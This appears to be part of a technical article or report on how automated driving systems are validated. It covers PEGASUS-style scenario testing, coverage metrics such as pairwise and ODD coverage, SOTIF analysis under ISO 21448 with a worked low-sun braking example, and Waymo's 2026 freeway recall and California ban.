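Scenario tests mainly estimate the probability of a crash once a situation is critical. How often critical situations arise depends on how the car drives the rest of the time. A highway chauffeur that keeps the legal distance leaves a larger gap in front of it than most people do, so other drivers will probably cut in more often. Cut-in rates measured in human traffic would then be too low for it. If a car halves the risk of crashing in each cut-in but attracts twice as many cut-ins, its overall risk of a cut-in crash stays the same. Human drivers also keep many situations from becoming critical by anticipating them, though how many is unknown.

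Bosch proposed judging instead whether the car's own behaviour had caused a critical situation or failed to reduce the danger, much as traffic law assigns blame. This works fairly well for a late reaction to a cut-in, where braking may be the only proper option. It is much harder to judge whether the car should have slowed ten seconds earlier to let someone in. The partners decided they could not develop such a measure in the time left and recommended it for later projects.

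Other gaps affect what a developer can claim from the tests:

- The use cases left out handovers between the car and the person in the driver's seat, as well as misuse. For a level 3 system this is a serious omission, because the design relies on the person taking over when asked.
- The project had no accepted measure of whether a simulation or a sensor model was valid enough for a given test.
- Filtering recordings for dangerous moments misses automation risks. A situation that is harmless with a person at the wheel becomes dangerous only when the machine misreads it, so nothing in the recording marks it as worth testing.

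The filtering problem seems the hardest to fix with more data, since more recordings of human driving would pass through the same filter. Speh and colleagues suggest looking for such risks by analysing the system itself and by modelling how objects in traffic relate to each other, which can generate scenarios that nobody has recorded. They also suggest using the randomly varied tests to try scenarios that were left out of the selection, to check whether they should have been included.

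### From motorways to cities

Two successor projects, SET Level and VVM (Verification and Validation Methods), extended the method to level 4 and 5 driving in cities. According to a presentation by Galbas, SET Level ran from March 2019 to August 2022 with 20 partners, and VVM ran from July 2019 to June 2023 with 23 partners.

To cover city streets, Scholtes and colleagues defined the six layers more carefully. They moved permanent signs and road markings into layer 1, which now shows where and how vehicles may drive. Layer 2 now holds roadside structures such as buildings, trees and street lamps, which motorway testers had mostly ignored. A traffic light is in layer 1, but its current state is in layer 6. A falling tree is in layer 4 and moves to layer 3 once it lies on the road.

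SET Level contributed a simulation architecture for testing individual components, such as a sensor model or a driving function. VVM worked on the overall method. The *VV Methods Safety Assurance Position Paper* (Galbas, Nolte and colleagues, 2024) describes "core scenarios", logical scenarios chosen to represent the whole operational design domain with as few entries and as little overlap as possible. PEGASUS had concentrated on testing, whereas VVM's developers use the same scenarios from the start, to look for hazards and specify how the car should behave. VVM also added a procedure for comparing the estimated risk with the risk society accepts, and a template for the safety argument.

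Developers check the core scenarios by sorting observations from real traffic into them. An observation that fits none of them shows that the set is incomplete, but finding no such observation does not prove the set complete, because recordings may miss rare situations.

The open problems that Galbas and colleagues list make it hard to accept their claim that the approach can "convincingly prove the safety of an automated driving system". There are still more possible combinations of risk factors than any realistic test budget could cover, and repeating every test after each update would cost too much. Developers also need methods for combining the risks estimated in separate scenarios into one figure for the whole operational design domain, a problem PEGASUS was unable to solve for motorways.

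## What does scenario coverage measure?

Scenario coverage measures how much of a chosen list the tests have exercised. The list may contain weather conditions, types of traffic situation, combinations of speed and distance, or written requirements. A developer who reports 90% coverage has tested 90% of the entries on one such list, so the figure means little to anyone who hasn't seen the list.

### A fraction of what?

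In its simplest form, the calculation is

coverage = (listed items that at least one test exercised) / (all listed items)

Testers call the items "bins". A bin can be a category, such as fog, or a range of values, such as speeds from 80 to 90 km/h. The table shows the main kinds of coverage, with invented examples.

| Kind of coverage | What the denominator counts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| ODD attributes | Bins of the attributes in the operational design domain (ODD) | Tests in 2 of 3 rainfall bins: 67% |
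| Scenario categories | Types of situation, such as cut-ins | Tests of 8 of 10 categories: 80% |
| Parameter space | Cells made by dividing every parameter range of a logical scenario into bins | Tests in 200 of 800 cells: 25% |
| Behavioural competencies | Things the car must be able to do, such as merging | Tests of 15 of 21 behaviours: 71% |
| Requirements | Written requirements | Tests of 180 of 200 requirements: 90% |
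| Combinations of attributes | Pairs, triples or larger groups of values | Tests of 900 of 1,125 pairs: 80% |

Developers may need several of these figures. ISO 34505, an international standard on turning scenarios into test cases, deals with coverage of requirements, the operational domain and test criteria, according to BSI.

The same tests can score very differently on different lists. The cut-in in the previous section had four parameters. Dividing their ranges at the same steps gives 5 bins for the ego vehicle's speed, 10 for the gap, 4 for the relative speed and 4 for the duration of the lane change. If parameter i has vᵢ bins, a tester can count:

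- single bins: Σ vᵢ = 5 + 10 + 4 + 4 = 23
- pairs of bins from two different parameters: Σ vᵢvⱼ = 186
- full combinations: v₁ × v₂ × v₃ × v₄ = 800

Coverage depends on which list the tests are measured against. Ten well-chosen tests can hit all 23 single bins (100%). Each test contains six pairs of bins, so the same ten tests cover at most 60 of the 186 pairs (32%). They cover 10 of the 800 full combinations (1.25%).

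Some published "coverage" figures are average ratings rather than fractions of a list. *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Automated Driving* (2025) gives scenario-generation methods an "ODD Coverage Score", which averages marks for six qualities, including road types and how easily a user can control the scenario. Each mark is at least 0.10 and the average is multiplied by 100, so no method can score below 10.

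### Combinations of conditions

Ten attributes with five values each have 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 full combinations. At 20 seconds per test, one simulator running in real time would need just over six years to run each once.

Pairwise coverage requires much less: every value of one attribute must occur at least once with every value of every other attribute. Ten attributes with five values each form 45 pairs of attributes, and each of these has 25 pairs of values, for a total of 1,125 value pairs. A single test covers 45 of them, one for each pair of attributes.

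Covering all the pairs takes at least 25 tests, because any two attributes have 25 combinations of values. For ten attributes, 25 tests are too few, because each pair of values would have to occur exactly once, and that is possible with at most six attributes of five values each. Fifty tests are enough, because a tester can combine two 25-test plans so that any two of the ten attributes appear in all their combinations in at least one plan. The 50 tests take 17 minutes of simulation instead of six years.

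Pairwise coverage needs fewer tests because it doesn't count larger combinations. The ten attributes have 15,000 triples of values, and 50 tests can contain at most 6,000 of them, or 40%. Suppose the Norhaven robotaxi fails to detect pedestrians only when it is night, the rain is near the permitted limit and visibility is near 200 m. A test suite with full pairwise coverage might include rain at night with a clear view, poor visibility on a dry night, and rain with poor visibility by day. It would cover every pair in the dangerous combination without testing all three conditions together. Pairs also have no order, so braking before a lane change and braking after it count as the same pair unless the tester lists them separately.

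Engineers usually measure coverage for one factor at a time or for interactions between two or three factors, according to *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (Mühlenstädt and Bause, 2026). *WM-Cov* (2026), for example, takes a weighted average of single-dimension and pairwise coverage.

Testers also have to remove impossible combinations, such as snow at 35 °C, from the denominator, or they can never reach 100%. But removing an untested combination that does occur raises the score and hides the gap.

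### Writing a coverage goal

In OpenSCENARIO DSL, a language for describing traffic scenarios, a tester can attach the list of bins to the scenario itself. ASAM's *Coverage*, a chapter of the language's documentation, defines a "cover" instruction for this. A goal for the cut-in could look like this:

```
cover(ego_speed, unit: kph, range: [80..130], every: 10,
      event: change_lane_start)
cover(gap, unit: m, range: [10..60], every: 5,
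      event: change_lane_start, target: 5)
cover(speed_and_gap, items: [ego_speed, gap],
      event: change_lane_start)
```

The first instruction creates five speed bins and records the speed when the other car starts to change lanes. The second creates ten gap bins and treats a bin as complete only after five tests fall in it. The third creates 50 bins, one for each combination of speed bin and gap bin. Other options let the tester ignore certain values or mark values that would indicate a malfunction.

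A team that reuses the scenario can override these settings without editing the original. This is useful because the team's car may have a different ODD, but it also changes the coverage score. Suppose one test per bin is enough and the team has run five tests, with gaps of 12, 22, 32, 42 and 52 m. With 5 m bins, the tests fill five of ten bins, so coverage is 50%. If the team widens the bins to 10 m, the same five tests give 100%.

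ASAM describes the grade as the number of observed bins divided by the total number of bins, but the specification does not include the calculation, so two tools could grade the same tests differently.

### Does a collection of scenarios cover the road?

Scenarios taken from recorded traffic can miss situations, either because nobody recorded them or because nobody turned the recording into a scenario. *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment* (de Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp, 2024), from the Dutch research organisation TNO, presents separate measures for these two problems. Some show whether the collected scenarios cover the ODD, and others show whether they cover everything relevant in the recordings.

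The measures were tested on highD, a set of drone videos showing more than 40,000 km of driving at six places on German motorways. Treating each vehicle in turn as the ego vehicle gave 109,986 short recordings. Software then extracted over 200,000 scenarios in ten categories, such as cut-ins and overtaking.

To answer the question about the ODD, the researchers attached 18 tags to the scenarios. The tags describe the surrounding vehicles: whether they are cars or trucks, where they are, whether they are much faster or slower than the ego vehicle, and what they are doing. The measure is

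coverage(n) = Σ min(n, N(L, C)) / (n × number of tags × number of categories)

Here N(L, C) is the number of scenarios in category C with tag L, and n is the number wanted for each of the 180 combinations of tag and category. Because of the minimum, extra common scenarios can't make up for a shortage of rare ones.

Every combination had at least ten scenarios, so coverage was 100% for n = 10. For n = 100, nine combinations had too few scenarios, and coverage calculated from the published counts was 96.6%. In the rarest combination, which had 12 scenarios, the ego vehicle changes lanes in front of another vehicle while a nearby vehicle moves to the right.

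None of the 18 tags concerns rain, light or the shape of the road, so the figure would still be 100% if every recording came from a sunny afternoon. De Gelder and colleagues suggest calculating separate figures with tags for weather and road types, which would expose missing conditions like these.

The simplest measure for the question about the recordings is the share of recorded moments that belong to at least one scenario, which was about 75%. In the remaining moments, either there was no other vehicle or none fitted any of the ten categories. Adding a category for "no vehicle ahead" would raise the figure to 100% without any new data. The researchers warn that a category as broad as "driving on a motorway" would also give 100% while missing important details.

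A stricter measure counts vehicles instead of moments:

coverage = (nearby vehicles with a main part in at least one scenario) / (all nearby vehicles)

It reached 100% only for vehicles in the ego vehicle's lane and no more than 10 m ahead. At 15 m it missed some vehicles, because the second car ahead can be that close in a traffic jam, and that car has no main part in any category. The same is true of vehicles two lanes away. The fourth measure calculates the share of each nearby vehicle's time near the ego vehicle during which it belongs to a scenario, then averages these shares. For most groups of vehicles the result was slightly lower still, because a vehicle can be nearby before or after its scenario.

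Adding categories for rare situations covers more of the recordings but tends to lower coverage of the operational design domain, because each new category needs examples with every tag. Errors in the extraction software also affect measured coverage, which goes up if the software reports cut-ins that never happened.

### Where the list comes from

One way to build a list of scenarios is to start with what the car has to do. *From Operational Design Domain to Action* (2026) uses the PEGASUS layers to define three operational domains and derives 21 behavioural competencies from them. It describes every behaviour with the same five-part template, separates speed control from steering, and applies criteria for safety, rule compliance, comfort and efficiency to each. Combining the behaviours with parameter ranges from the layers produces families of concrete scenarios with pass and fail criteria.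 If a tester crossed all 21 behaviours with three types of weather and three light levels, the denominator for coverage would be 189 combinations.

The resulting taxonomy shows that, of the three domains, the "hub" domain has the fewest benchmarks. This domain includes entering staging areas and docking, and the paper gives high priority to the moment when an automated system has to switch to its fallback there. A list of weather and road types would not have shown this gap, because it contains no behaviours. But a list of behaviours is a proposal for what to count, and someone still has to run the tests and show that the list is long enough.

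Mühlenstädt and Bause started from the arrangement of vehicles instead. They turned each traffic scene into a graph whose nodes are road users and whose links show who is following, beside or driving towards whom. They then drew 18 typical patterns by hand, such as a cut-in or a row of vehicles at an intersection, and searched for them in the scene graphs. The data were 17,000 real scenes from the Argoverse 2.0 dataset, recorded in six US cities, and 2,050 scenes from the CARLA simulator.

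The patterns accounted for 62% of the nodes. Comparing the two datasets was more informative than this overall figure:

| Pattern | Share of Argoverse scenes | Share of CARLA scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle ahead leaves the lane at an intersection | 8.2% | 0.3% |
| Oncoming traffic at an intersection | 9.1% | 2.6% |
| One vehicle simply following another | 31.8% | 42.3% |

The simulated traffic was too simple, especially at intersections. A yes-or-no measure would not have shown this, because the first pattern appeared in about six of the 2,050 scenes (0.3%), enough to count as covered. Even where a pattern was common in both datasets, CARLA lacked some of the speeds found in real traffic.

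For scenes that fit no pattern, Mühlenstädt and Bause trained a neural network to convert each graph into 192 numbers, so that similar scenes end up close together. A tester could then look for regions with many real scenes and no simulated ones. This avoids listing patterns by hand, but the result is harder to interpret because the regions have no names. The paper presents maps and examples of similar scenes but no coverage percentage based on this method.

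Each of these lists is useful only if scenes can be sorted into its categories. A person needs 10 to 15 minutes to sort each scene, according to *SCOUT* (Yildiz, Thornton and colleagues, 2025), which presents a system that does this automatically. The system uses 68 types of conflict from a large US study of everyday driving, such as a vehicle turning across another's path.

The researchers used 90,000 scenes from the fleet of Nuro, a self-driving company. They fine-tuned a vision-language model on 8,000 labelled scenes and used it to label 80,000 more. They then trained SCOUT, a much smaller network, to reproduce those labels from features that the car's perception software had already calculated. On a test set of 2,000 scenes, SCOUT had an average F1 score of 0.80, compared with 0.84 for the large model. F1 combines the share of reported conflicts that are correct with the share of actual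 conflicts found. SCOUT took 7.3 seconds, and the large model took 69.4.

The experiment measured how well SCOUT labels scenes, and it gives no coverage percentage for the fleet. The reference labels came mostly from automated rules, although the researchers treat them as human labels. An F1 of 0.80 may be good enough to estimate how common a conflict is, but it is risky for deciding whether a rare bin is empty, because one false label among 90,000 scenes would mark an empty bin as covered. A person should probably check the scenes in every bin that has only a few.

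### Does higher coverage find more failures?

If coverage is a good guide to testing, test suites with higher coverage should reveal more faults. The few direct experiments give only weak support for this.

In *Situation Coverage Testing for a Simulated Autonomous Car*, Hawkins and Alexander (2019) planted seven faults in the software of a simple simulated car, such as a shorter sensor range. They described each road map by three distances, such as the distance from the start to the target, and divided each into six levels, which made 216 bins. One testing method ran a map only if it filled an empty bin, while the other ran random maps for the same amount of computing time.

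The first method covered about 80% of the bins and the random method 36%, yet both found all seven faults. Each map chosen for coverage revealed slightly more faults on average than a randomly chosen map (5.05 compared with 4.50). The differences were largest for two faults that appeared only during overtaking, probably because the coverage method favoured longer journeys. In a further set of runs with coverage between 38% and 68%, coverage explained only about 17% of the variation in how often the tests found faults (r² = 0.17).

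This experiment tested the idea only on faults that were easy to find. Hawkins and Alexander chose them because the car was so unreliable that about a third of runs ended in an accident or similar error even without a planted fault. They expect coverage to help more with mature software, where the remaining faults appear only in unusual circumstances. That is plausible, but their experiment doesn't show it.

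In *Towards Reliable AI*, Neelofar and Aleti (2023) used two larger test suites, one with 28,964 scenarios for the Apollo driving software and one with 5,639 for lane keeping. They placed every scenario on a two-dimensional map, using the features that best separated failed tests from passed ones. Coverage was the share of the map's feasible area that the tests occupied. Across 30 samples of 2,500 scenarios, coverage correlated only moderately with the number of failures, and the correlation was not statistically significant.

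Their paper does report a strong correlation for another measure, the area of the map in which failures dominate. But testers can calculate that area only after seeing which tests failed, so they can't use it to predict which suite will find more failures. The researchers also set the share of failing scenarios in each sample themselves, from 5% to 75%. The experiment therefore shows which measures follow the number of failed tests, but not that widening a test suite uncovers new faults, because many failed tests may have the same cause.

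Coverage can fall as tests become more useful. *Assessing Behaviour Coverage in a Multi-Agent System Simulation for Autonomous Vehicle Testing* (Franco-Vivo, 2025) simulated pedestrians on a straight two-lane road. A test counted as interesting if a pedestrian stepped into the car's path while a collision was still avoidable. When there were few pedestrians, those with better decision-making produced a greater number of interesting tests but lower situation coverage. The simulation ended each test as soon as it became interesting, so uneventful tests ran longer and covered more situations.

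Code coverage, the share of a program's lines that tests run, is the usual measure in software testing, but it does not solve the problem either. *DriveFuzz* (2022) tested the open-source driving software Autoware for six hours by altering driving scenarios to provoke mistakes. Code coverage soon levelled off at about 32%, but the car continued to show new behaviour, including collisions and speeding. Some of the unused code was for graphics or alternative controllers, so running it would have shown nothing about the car's driving.

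These experiments used simulators and research software, and they measured coverage in different ways, so they don't rule out a stronger link for a commercial robotaxi. But given their results, a developer who relies on such a link has to demonstrate it for the particular list and software.

### What the percentage leaves out

A test counts toward coverage whether the car passes or fails. Coverage could reach 100% even if the car crashed in every test, so it has to be reported alongside the test results.

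Even a pass applies only to the tested values, which may not represent the whole bin. In the earlier cut-in example with a closing speed of 40 km/h, a careful driver needed a gap of 21.4 m to avoid a crash. The bin from 20 to 25 m therefore includes some gaps where a crash is unavoidable and others where the car should prevent one. A single test at 20.5 m fills the bin without showing what the car does at 22 m.

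Narrower bins reduce this problem but increase the number of tests. Another remedy is to test where behaviour is likely to change. *ODD boundary coverage* (Learnout, 2026), a conference talk by the co-founder of a company that offers such analysis, proposes measuring whether tests exercise the limits of the ODD. In Norhaven, that would mean testing just below and just above the rainfall limit of 7.6 mm/h. These tests would not reveal the 21.4 m threshold, which depends on braking and reaction time and does not appear in any ODD.

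A simple coverage figure also ignores how often a situation occurs. Suppose two developers use the same list of ten weather conditions and each tests nine. One leaves out light rain and the other leaves out hail. Both report 90%, although the first has skipped something its cars will meet every week. The risk on the road is

risk = Σ (how often situation i occurs × chance of a crash in situation i)

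whereas coverage gives every bin the same weight. This is one reason why Zhao and colleagues want scenario testing to have a statistical basis, such as the probability of failure in each scenario.

Weighting the bins by frequency would correct the weather example but give too little weight to rare, dangerous scenarios. Children run out from behind parked vans so rarely that leaving this scenario out would hardly lower the score. Weighting by both frequency and severity would be better, but it needs the scenario probabilities that the PEGASUS partners could not obtain.

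The most serious omission is anything that nobody put on the list. If the Norhaven list has no entry for wet leaves, the robotaxi can reach 100% coverage without driving over them. Running more tests cannot correct this, because it doesn't add entries to the list.

### Why testers count anyway

Supporters of coverage metrics can accept most of these objections because they mainly want to use the metrics to find gaps. A team that has run a million simulations may not know that hardly any took place at an intersection. Mühlenstädt and Bause's comparison revealed this gap in their CARLA scenes and showed which patterns to add. De Gelder and colleagues propose using their results to decide whether to collect more data, send cars to record a neglected part of the ODD, or add a scenario category. *Scenario Coverage*, by Bonny, Yildiz and Roy-Singh at Nuro (2026), shows a synthetic scene generated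 from a written description to fill a gap.

Drawing up the list may help even before anyone runs a test. Hawkins and Alexander argue that listing terrain, weather and other road users makes analysts think of more cases. Because this is an indirect way of designing tests, analysts are also less likely to repeat the developers' wrong assumptions.

This is a good reason to use coverage to decide what to test next, which requires knowing only which bins are empty or thinly filled. It doesn't justify releasing a car because coverage has passed some threshold. De Gelder and colleagues leave the choice of threshold to future research, and the experiments on finding faults provide no basis for choosing one. A fixed target could also do harm, since a team short of time can reach it by widening bins, excluding awkward combinations or adding a broad category. An outside reviewer can detect this only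 if the developer publishes the bins, the exclusions and the number of tests in each bin along with the percentage.

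## How does SOTIF analysis deal with situations nobody has listed?

Safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF) is the absence of unreasonable risk from a system that works as built but is inadequate for the situation. Developers who follow the SOTIF standard, ISO 21448, search for situations in which the car would behave dangerously, then improve the car or restrict where it may drive. Because the search will miss some situations, they also test the car long enough to estimate how often it still behaves dangerously. The estimate includes situations nobody has listed, as long as the traffic in the tests resembles the traffic the car will meet in service.

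### Hazards without a fault

ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022) covers hazards that can arise even when a car's electrical and electronic systems have no faults, such as software misreading the picture from a working camera. It applies to every level of driving automation from 1 to 5. An older standard, ISO 26262, deals with faults in those systems, such as a broken sensor or a software bug, and assumes that a car without them is safe.

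The standard calls the underlying weakness a functional insufficiency. It may lie in the specification, for example if nobody specified how the car should handle an uncommon road sign, or in the technology, such as a sensor's limited range. A triggering condition is a feature of a scenario that turns the weakness into hazardous behaviour. In one of ISO's examples, an emergency braking system on a highway mistakes a road sign for a vehicle and brakes. The weakness is inaccurate recognition, and the triggering condition is whatever made the sign look like a vehicle.

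ISO 21448 also covers foreseeable misuse, such as a driver falling asleep while supervising a level 2 system. It excludes cyberattacks and deliberate abuse.

Putze, Westhofen and colleagues (2023) point out in *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* that the SOTIF standard never defines "hazardous behaviour", although its definitions of "hazard" and "triggering condition" depend on the term. They suggest defining it as "behaviour of the functionality which can lead to a hazard". The calculations below count hazardous behaviours, so without an agreed definition two teams could count different events.

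### Known and unknown scenarios

The standard sorts scenarios into four areas.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Area 1: the developers have listed the scenario, and the car handles it | Area 2: they have listed it, and the car behaves dangerously |
| **Unknown** | Area 4: nobody has listed it, but the car would handle it | Area 3: nobody has listed it, and the car would behave dangerously |

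SOTIF analysis aims to reduce the risk from areas 2 and 3, according to *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (Patel, Jung and Khatun, 2025). Discovering a hazardous scenario moves it from area 3 to area 2, and a successful design change moves it from area 2 to area 1.

A scenario's SOTIF area depends on the car, since wet leaves may be harmless to one robotaxi and hazardous to another. It also depends on the organisation assessing it. Birkemeyer, King and Schaefer (2023), in *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?*, found no objective line between known and unknown scenarios, because each manufacturer or test organisation may have its own database of known ones.

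### Following low sun through the process

Suppose the developers of the Norhaven robotaxi, an invented example, apply the standard. The steps below follow the summary in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025).

The developers start with the specification, including the operational design domain, and ask what the car could do that might hurt someone. For example, it could brake hard for no reason, and a vehicle behind could run into it. They may drop a hazardous behaviour from the analysis if it causes no harm or if people can generally control the outcome. Unnecessary hard braking meets neither condition, so they set a limit on the acceptable risk.

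Next they look for causes. A camera engineer points out that when the sun is low and straight ahead, flare in the lens can look like an object on the road. The triggering condition is the position of the sun, which the Norhaven rules don't mention.

If the risk is too high, the developers change the design. They could fit a lens hood, make the car check the radar before braking, or keep it off west-facing streets before sunset. They then repeat the analysis, because a change can create new hazards. For example, a car that waits for the radar may brake too late for a pedestrian the radar detects poorly.

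Once the design seems good enough, the developers plan the tests. They test known scenarios by varying the height of the sun, the haze and the wetness of the road, first with the camera software alone and then with the whole car.

To look for unknown scenarios, the developers drive ordinary routes for a long time. One morning the car brakes for sunlight reflected from a glass tram shelter. The sun is behind the car, so none of the low-sun tests included this situation. The scenario moves from area 3 (unknown and hazardous) to area 2 (known and hazardous), and the developers go back to the design.

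Before release, reviewers check whether the evidence supports the safety argument. After release, the developers monitor the fleet for unexplained braking, separately from any duty to report incidents to regulators. They need this monitoring even after thorough tests, because a new glass-fronted building could produce the same reflection on a street where the car had never had trouble.

### From an accident rate to test hours

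The acceptance criterion is the limit on acceptable risk. It can be an upper bound on the crash rate for each severity class, as *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023) suggests. A developer might derive it from human accident statistics, from the performance of existing systems, or from the principle that risk should be as low as reasonably practicable. A validation target is a test result that would show the car meets the criterion, such as a certain number of hours without hazardous behaviour. Putze and colleagues note that the standard promotes numerical criteria but also allows qualitative ones, so a developer can comply without calculating a rate.

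For those who do calculate, an annex to the standard breaks down the acceptable rate of harm:

A_H = R_HB × P(E|HB) × P(C|E) × P(S|C)

In the low-sun case, the terms are:

- A_H, the acceptable rate of serious injuries from this kind of crash
- R_HB, the rate of hazardous behaviour, here needless hard braking
- P(E|HB), the probability that a vehicle is close behind when the car brakes
- P(C|E), the probability that its driver then cannot avoid a crash
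- P(S|C), the probability that the crash seriously injures someone

Suppose the acceptable rate is 10⁻⁸ serious injuries per hour, and the three probabilities are 0.05, 0.1 and 0.01. Their product is 0.00005, so the car may brake needlessly at most 10⁻⁸ / 0.00005 = 2 × 10⁻⁴ times per hour, or once in 5,000 hours.

By the zero-failure formula used earlier for road deaths, showing this with 95% confidence takes about 3 / R_HB, or 15,000 hours of driving without needless braking. A hundred cars driving day and night could finish in about a week. Testing the injury rate directly would require 300 million hours without a serious injury, which would take the same cars more than 340 years.

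The test is strict. A car that brakes needlessly once in 5,000 hours has only a 5% chance of passing. To have a 95% chance, its rate of needless braking would have to be nearly 60 times lower than the permitted rate. If the car fails, the developers have to start a new test, usually after changing the car. They can't keep driving until the average improves, because that would give a bad car extra chances to pass.

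### What the three factors conceal

The entire reduction from 300 million hours to 15,000 comes from the three probabilities. The table shows what happens if they are larger.

| Vehicle close behind | Driver cannot avoid crash | Crash causes serious injury | Failure-free hours needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 15,000 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 30,000 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.02 | 120,000 |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 1.5 million |

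Doubling all three probabilities makes the required test eight times as long. A developer whose estimates are each half the true value could therefore pass the 15,000-hour test with a car that causes eight times the acceptable number of serious injuries. The evidence for the three probabilities has to be as good as the evidence from the test.

Putze and colleagues raise three objections to the formula. First, it ignores dependencies between the probabilities, each of which should strictly be conditional on everything that came before it. In low sun, for example, the driver behind faces the same glare as the camera. If the glare raises the driver's chance of failing to avoid the crash from 0.1 to 0.4, the injury rate is four times what the formula gives.

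Second, several hazardous behaviours can lead to the same harm, so developers have to add their risks together. If they divide the acceptable rate equally among ten behaviours with the same three probabilities, each behaviour needs 150,000 failure-free hours, but the same hours can count for all ten.

The third objection is that the probabilities can depend on the car itself, as cut-in rates did for the PEGASUS highway chauffeur, but the standard's example treats them as "known from field data". For instance, a robotaxi that drives more slowly than the surrounding traffic will more often have another vehicle close behind it.

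Putze and colleagues propose instead adding up the risk from every combination of triggering condition, hazardous behaviour and hazardous event. This corrects the arithmetic, but it assumes that harm arises only from combinations someone has identified. A measured rate of needless braking is cruder, but it includes braking for reasons nobody has thought of.

The same trade-off affects another shortcut in the standard, which Betschinske and colleagues describe. It splits the rate of hazardous behaviour into how often the triggering condition occurs and how often the car behaves hazardously when it does. Suppose the sun is low and ahead for 2% of driving time. A test that would take 15,000 hours of ordinary driving then needs only about 300 hours of driving into low sun, or somewhat more because the 2% is itself an estimate. The shortcut saves the other 14,700 hours, in which the car could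 have met the tram shelter.

### Searching for unknown hazards

Betschinske and colleagues assessed ten ways to reduce the amount of driving needed on real roads, including simulation, scenario tests and Bayesian statistics. They found that each had gaps or other substantial weaknesses, and that none could fully replace real driving. Researchers have nevertheless built tools that look for unknown hazards faster than ordinary driving would.

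*TeraSim* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2025) simulates ordinary traffic and adds "adversities", such as a pedestrian running a red light or a driver failing to brake. Each has a trigger condition and a probability based on real crash data. The simulator makes adversities more frequent when they are likely to be dangerous, then corrects for this when it estimates the crash rate. Sun, Yan and colleagues report that this makes the estimate 1,000 to 100,000 times faster.

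One study tested the Autoware driving software and presents one crash as an unknown hazard. Another vehicle cuts in, and Autoware brakes to a complete stop, then pulls away so slowly that the vehicle behind runs into it. Autoware did not cause the initial danger, but its slow restart contributed to the crash.

This may have been new to Autoware's developers, but Speh and colleagues had described a similar problem in the PEGASUS project in 2019, with a motorcyclist cutting in and a vehicle close behind. Both adversities in the crash were also of types that the simulator's designers had programmed. The simulator found a dangerous sequence of known events, which is useful because nobody can test all sequences by hand. But it cannot produce a type of event that nobody has put into it.

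In a separate test of about 6,000 simulated drives, Autoware crashed about once every 240 miles, roughly 2,000 times the human rate. It received the true positions of all surrounding objects and the state of the traffic lights, so perception errors, including any caused by low sun, could not have contributed to the crashes.

Language models can also propose scenarios. Hodge, Paterson and Alexander (2026), in *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios*, had one model write scenarios and another criticise them. After each batch ran in a simulator, the system either varied the scenarios that had caused problems or tried new ones. The researchers tested a simulated robot that had to visit numbered tiles in order without hitting obstacles. For each method, they ran 512 scenarios 50 times each.

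The robot completed about 80% of the runs in randomly generated scenarios and a smaller share in those written by the model. It did especially badly when obstacles were crowded around its starting point. In 50 runs of one such scenario, it had 89 collisions and ran out of time in 15 runs.

The comparison was not quite fair, though, because the model's scenarios usually had the maximum of ten obstacles and 20 tiles, while the random methods varied both numbers. Some of the extra failures may reflect harder tasks, so a random generator fixed at the maximum would have been a better baseline. Some of the model's scenarios had more than ten obstacles, which put them outside the robot's stated domain. The model also covered fewer arrangements, because it tended to produce patterns such as circles and blocking lines. Hodge and colleagues recommend using it alongside random generation.

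These tools illustrate a conflict that Birkemeyer and colleagues found in their review of 159 articles on scenario generation. SOTIF testing needs scenarios that represent the whole domain and scenarios that provoke hazardous behaviour. Methods that search for hazards tend to concentrate on a few hazardous areas, while methods that systematically combine scenario elements explore more widely but don't target hazards. The reviewers found no existing technique that met both needs, and they recommend combining techniques.

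The reviewers also found that none of the automated generation methods covered all the elements they thought a real road might contain, such as gravel, yellow lane markings, snow or a traffic light with a broken bulb. Their review covers work published before 2023, so it doesn't show what generators based on newer language models can do.

The wider literature has a similar weakness. Patel and colleagues reviewed 51 papers on SOTIF and list methods that researchers had tried on only one use case or had not tested in real traffic. Some relied on accident data from Germany alone. A method that has worked for emergency braking in simulation may be useful for a robotaxi, but that needs separate evidence.

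### Were Waymo's construction zones an unknown hazard?

In June 2026, Waymo recalled more than 3,800 robotaxis after at least 13 incidents in which its cars drove into highway construction zones (ABC7 San Francisco, *Waymo pulls nearly 3,900 robotaxis*, 2026). Some had driven past signs saying the ramp was closed (CBS News, *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*). In response, Waymo updated its software and paused freeway service (Miller, *Waymo recalls nearly 4,000 robotaxis after cars enter freeway work zones*, 2026).

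On 11 November, the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, calling their operation there "an imminent hazard to public safety". Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that the ban came after repeated incidents in active work zones and a video of a Waymo car trying to pass police who were holding back traffic. Waymo then stopped freeway rides in all its markets. KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'* reports that the restriction will stay in place until the company corrects the problems.

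By November, construction zones were a known hazard for these cars, since Waymo had recalled the cars over it five months earlier. Road works in general were a known situation long before that, as they are on ISO's list of attributes for an operational design domain and have their own layer in the PEGASUS model. Testing may well still have neglected them. Birkemeyer and colleagues found that this layer received less attention than the others in research on scenario generation.

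The exact triggering condition could still have been unknown. The scenario described in words as "the car approaches a closed freeway" includes many arrangements of signs, cones, barriers and parked trucks. Waymo may have tested hundreds of closures without testing the kind its cars later misread. If the cars in the later incidents had the updated software, the update either did not fix the original problem or fixed only some variants of it. In both cases, the remedy would be to test more variants of a situation already on the list.

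The attempt to pass the police is closer to a true unknown, because a developer might list road closures without thinking of officers who slow traffic by driving in front of it. But police do this routinely, so an expert on freeway operations could probably have listed it in advance.

ISO 21448 sets two conditions for acceptable risk. The total remaining risk must be low enough, and there must also be "no known scenario that could lead to an unreasonable risk for specific road users". Waymo's cars have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers, but this overall record cannot show that the second condition is met, because a low average can hide an unreasonable risk to a specific group, such as workers on a closed freeway. In SOTIF terms, California imposed a functional restriction, much like keeping the Norhaven robotaxi off west-facing streets before sunset.

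### The heavy-tail objection

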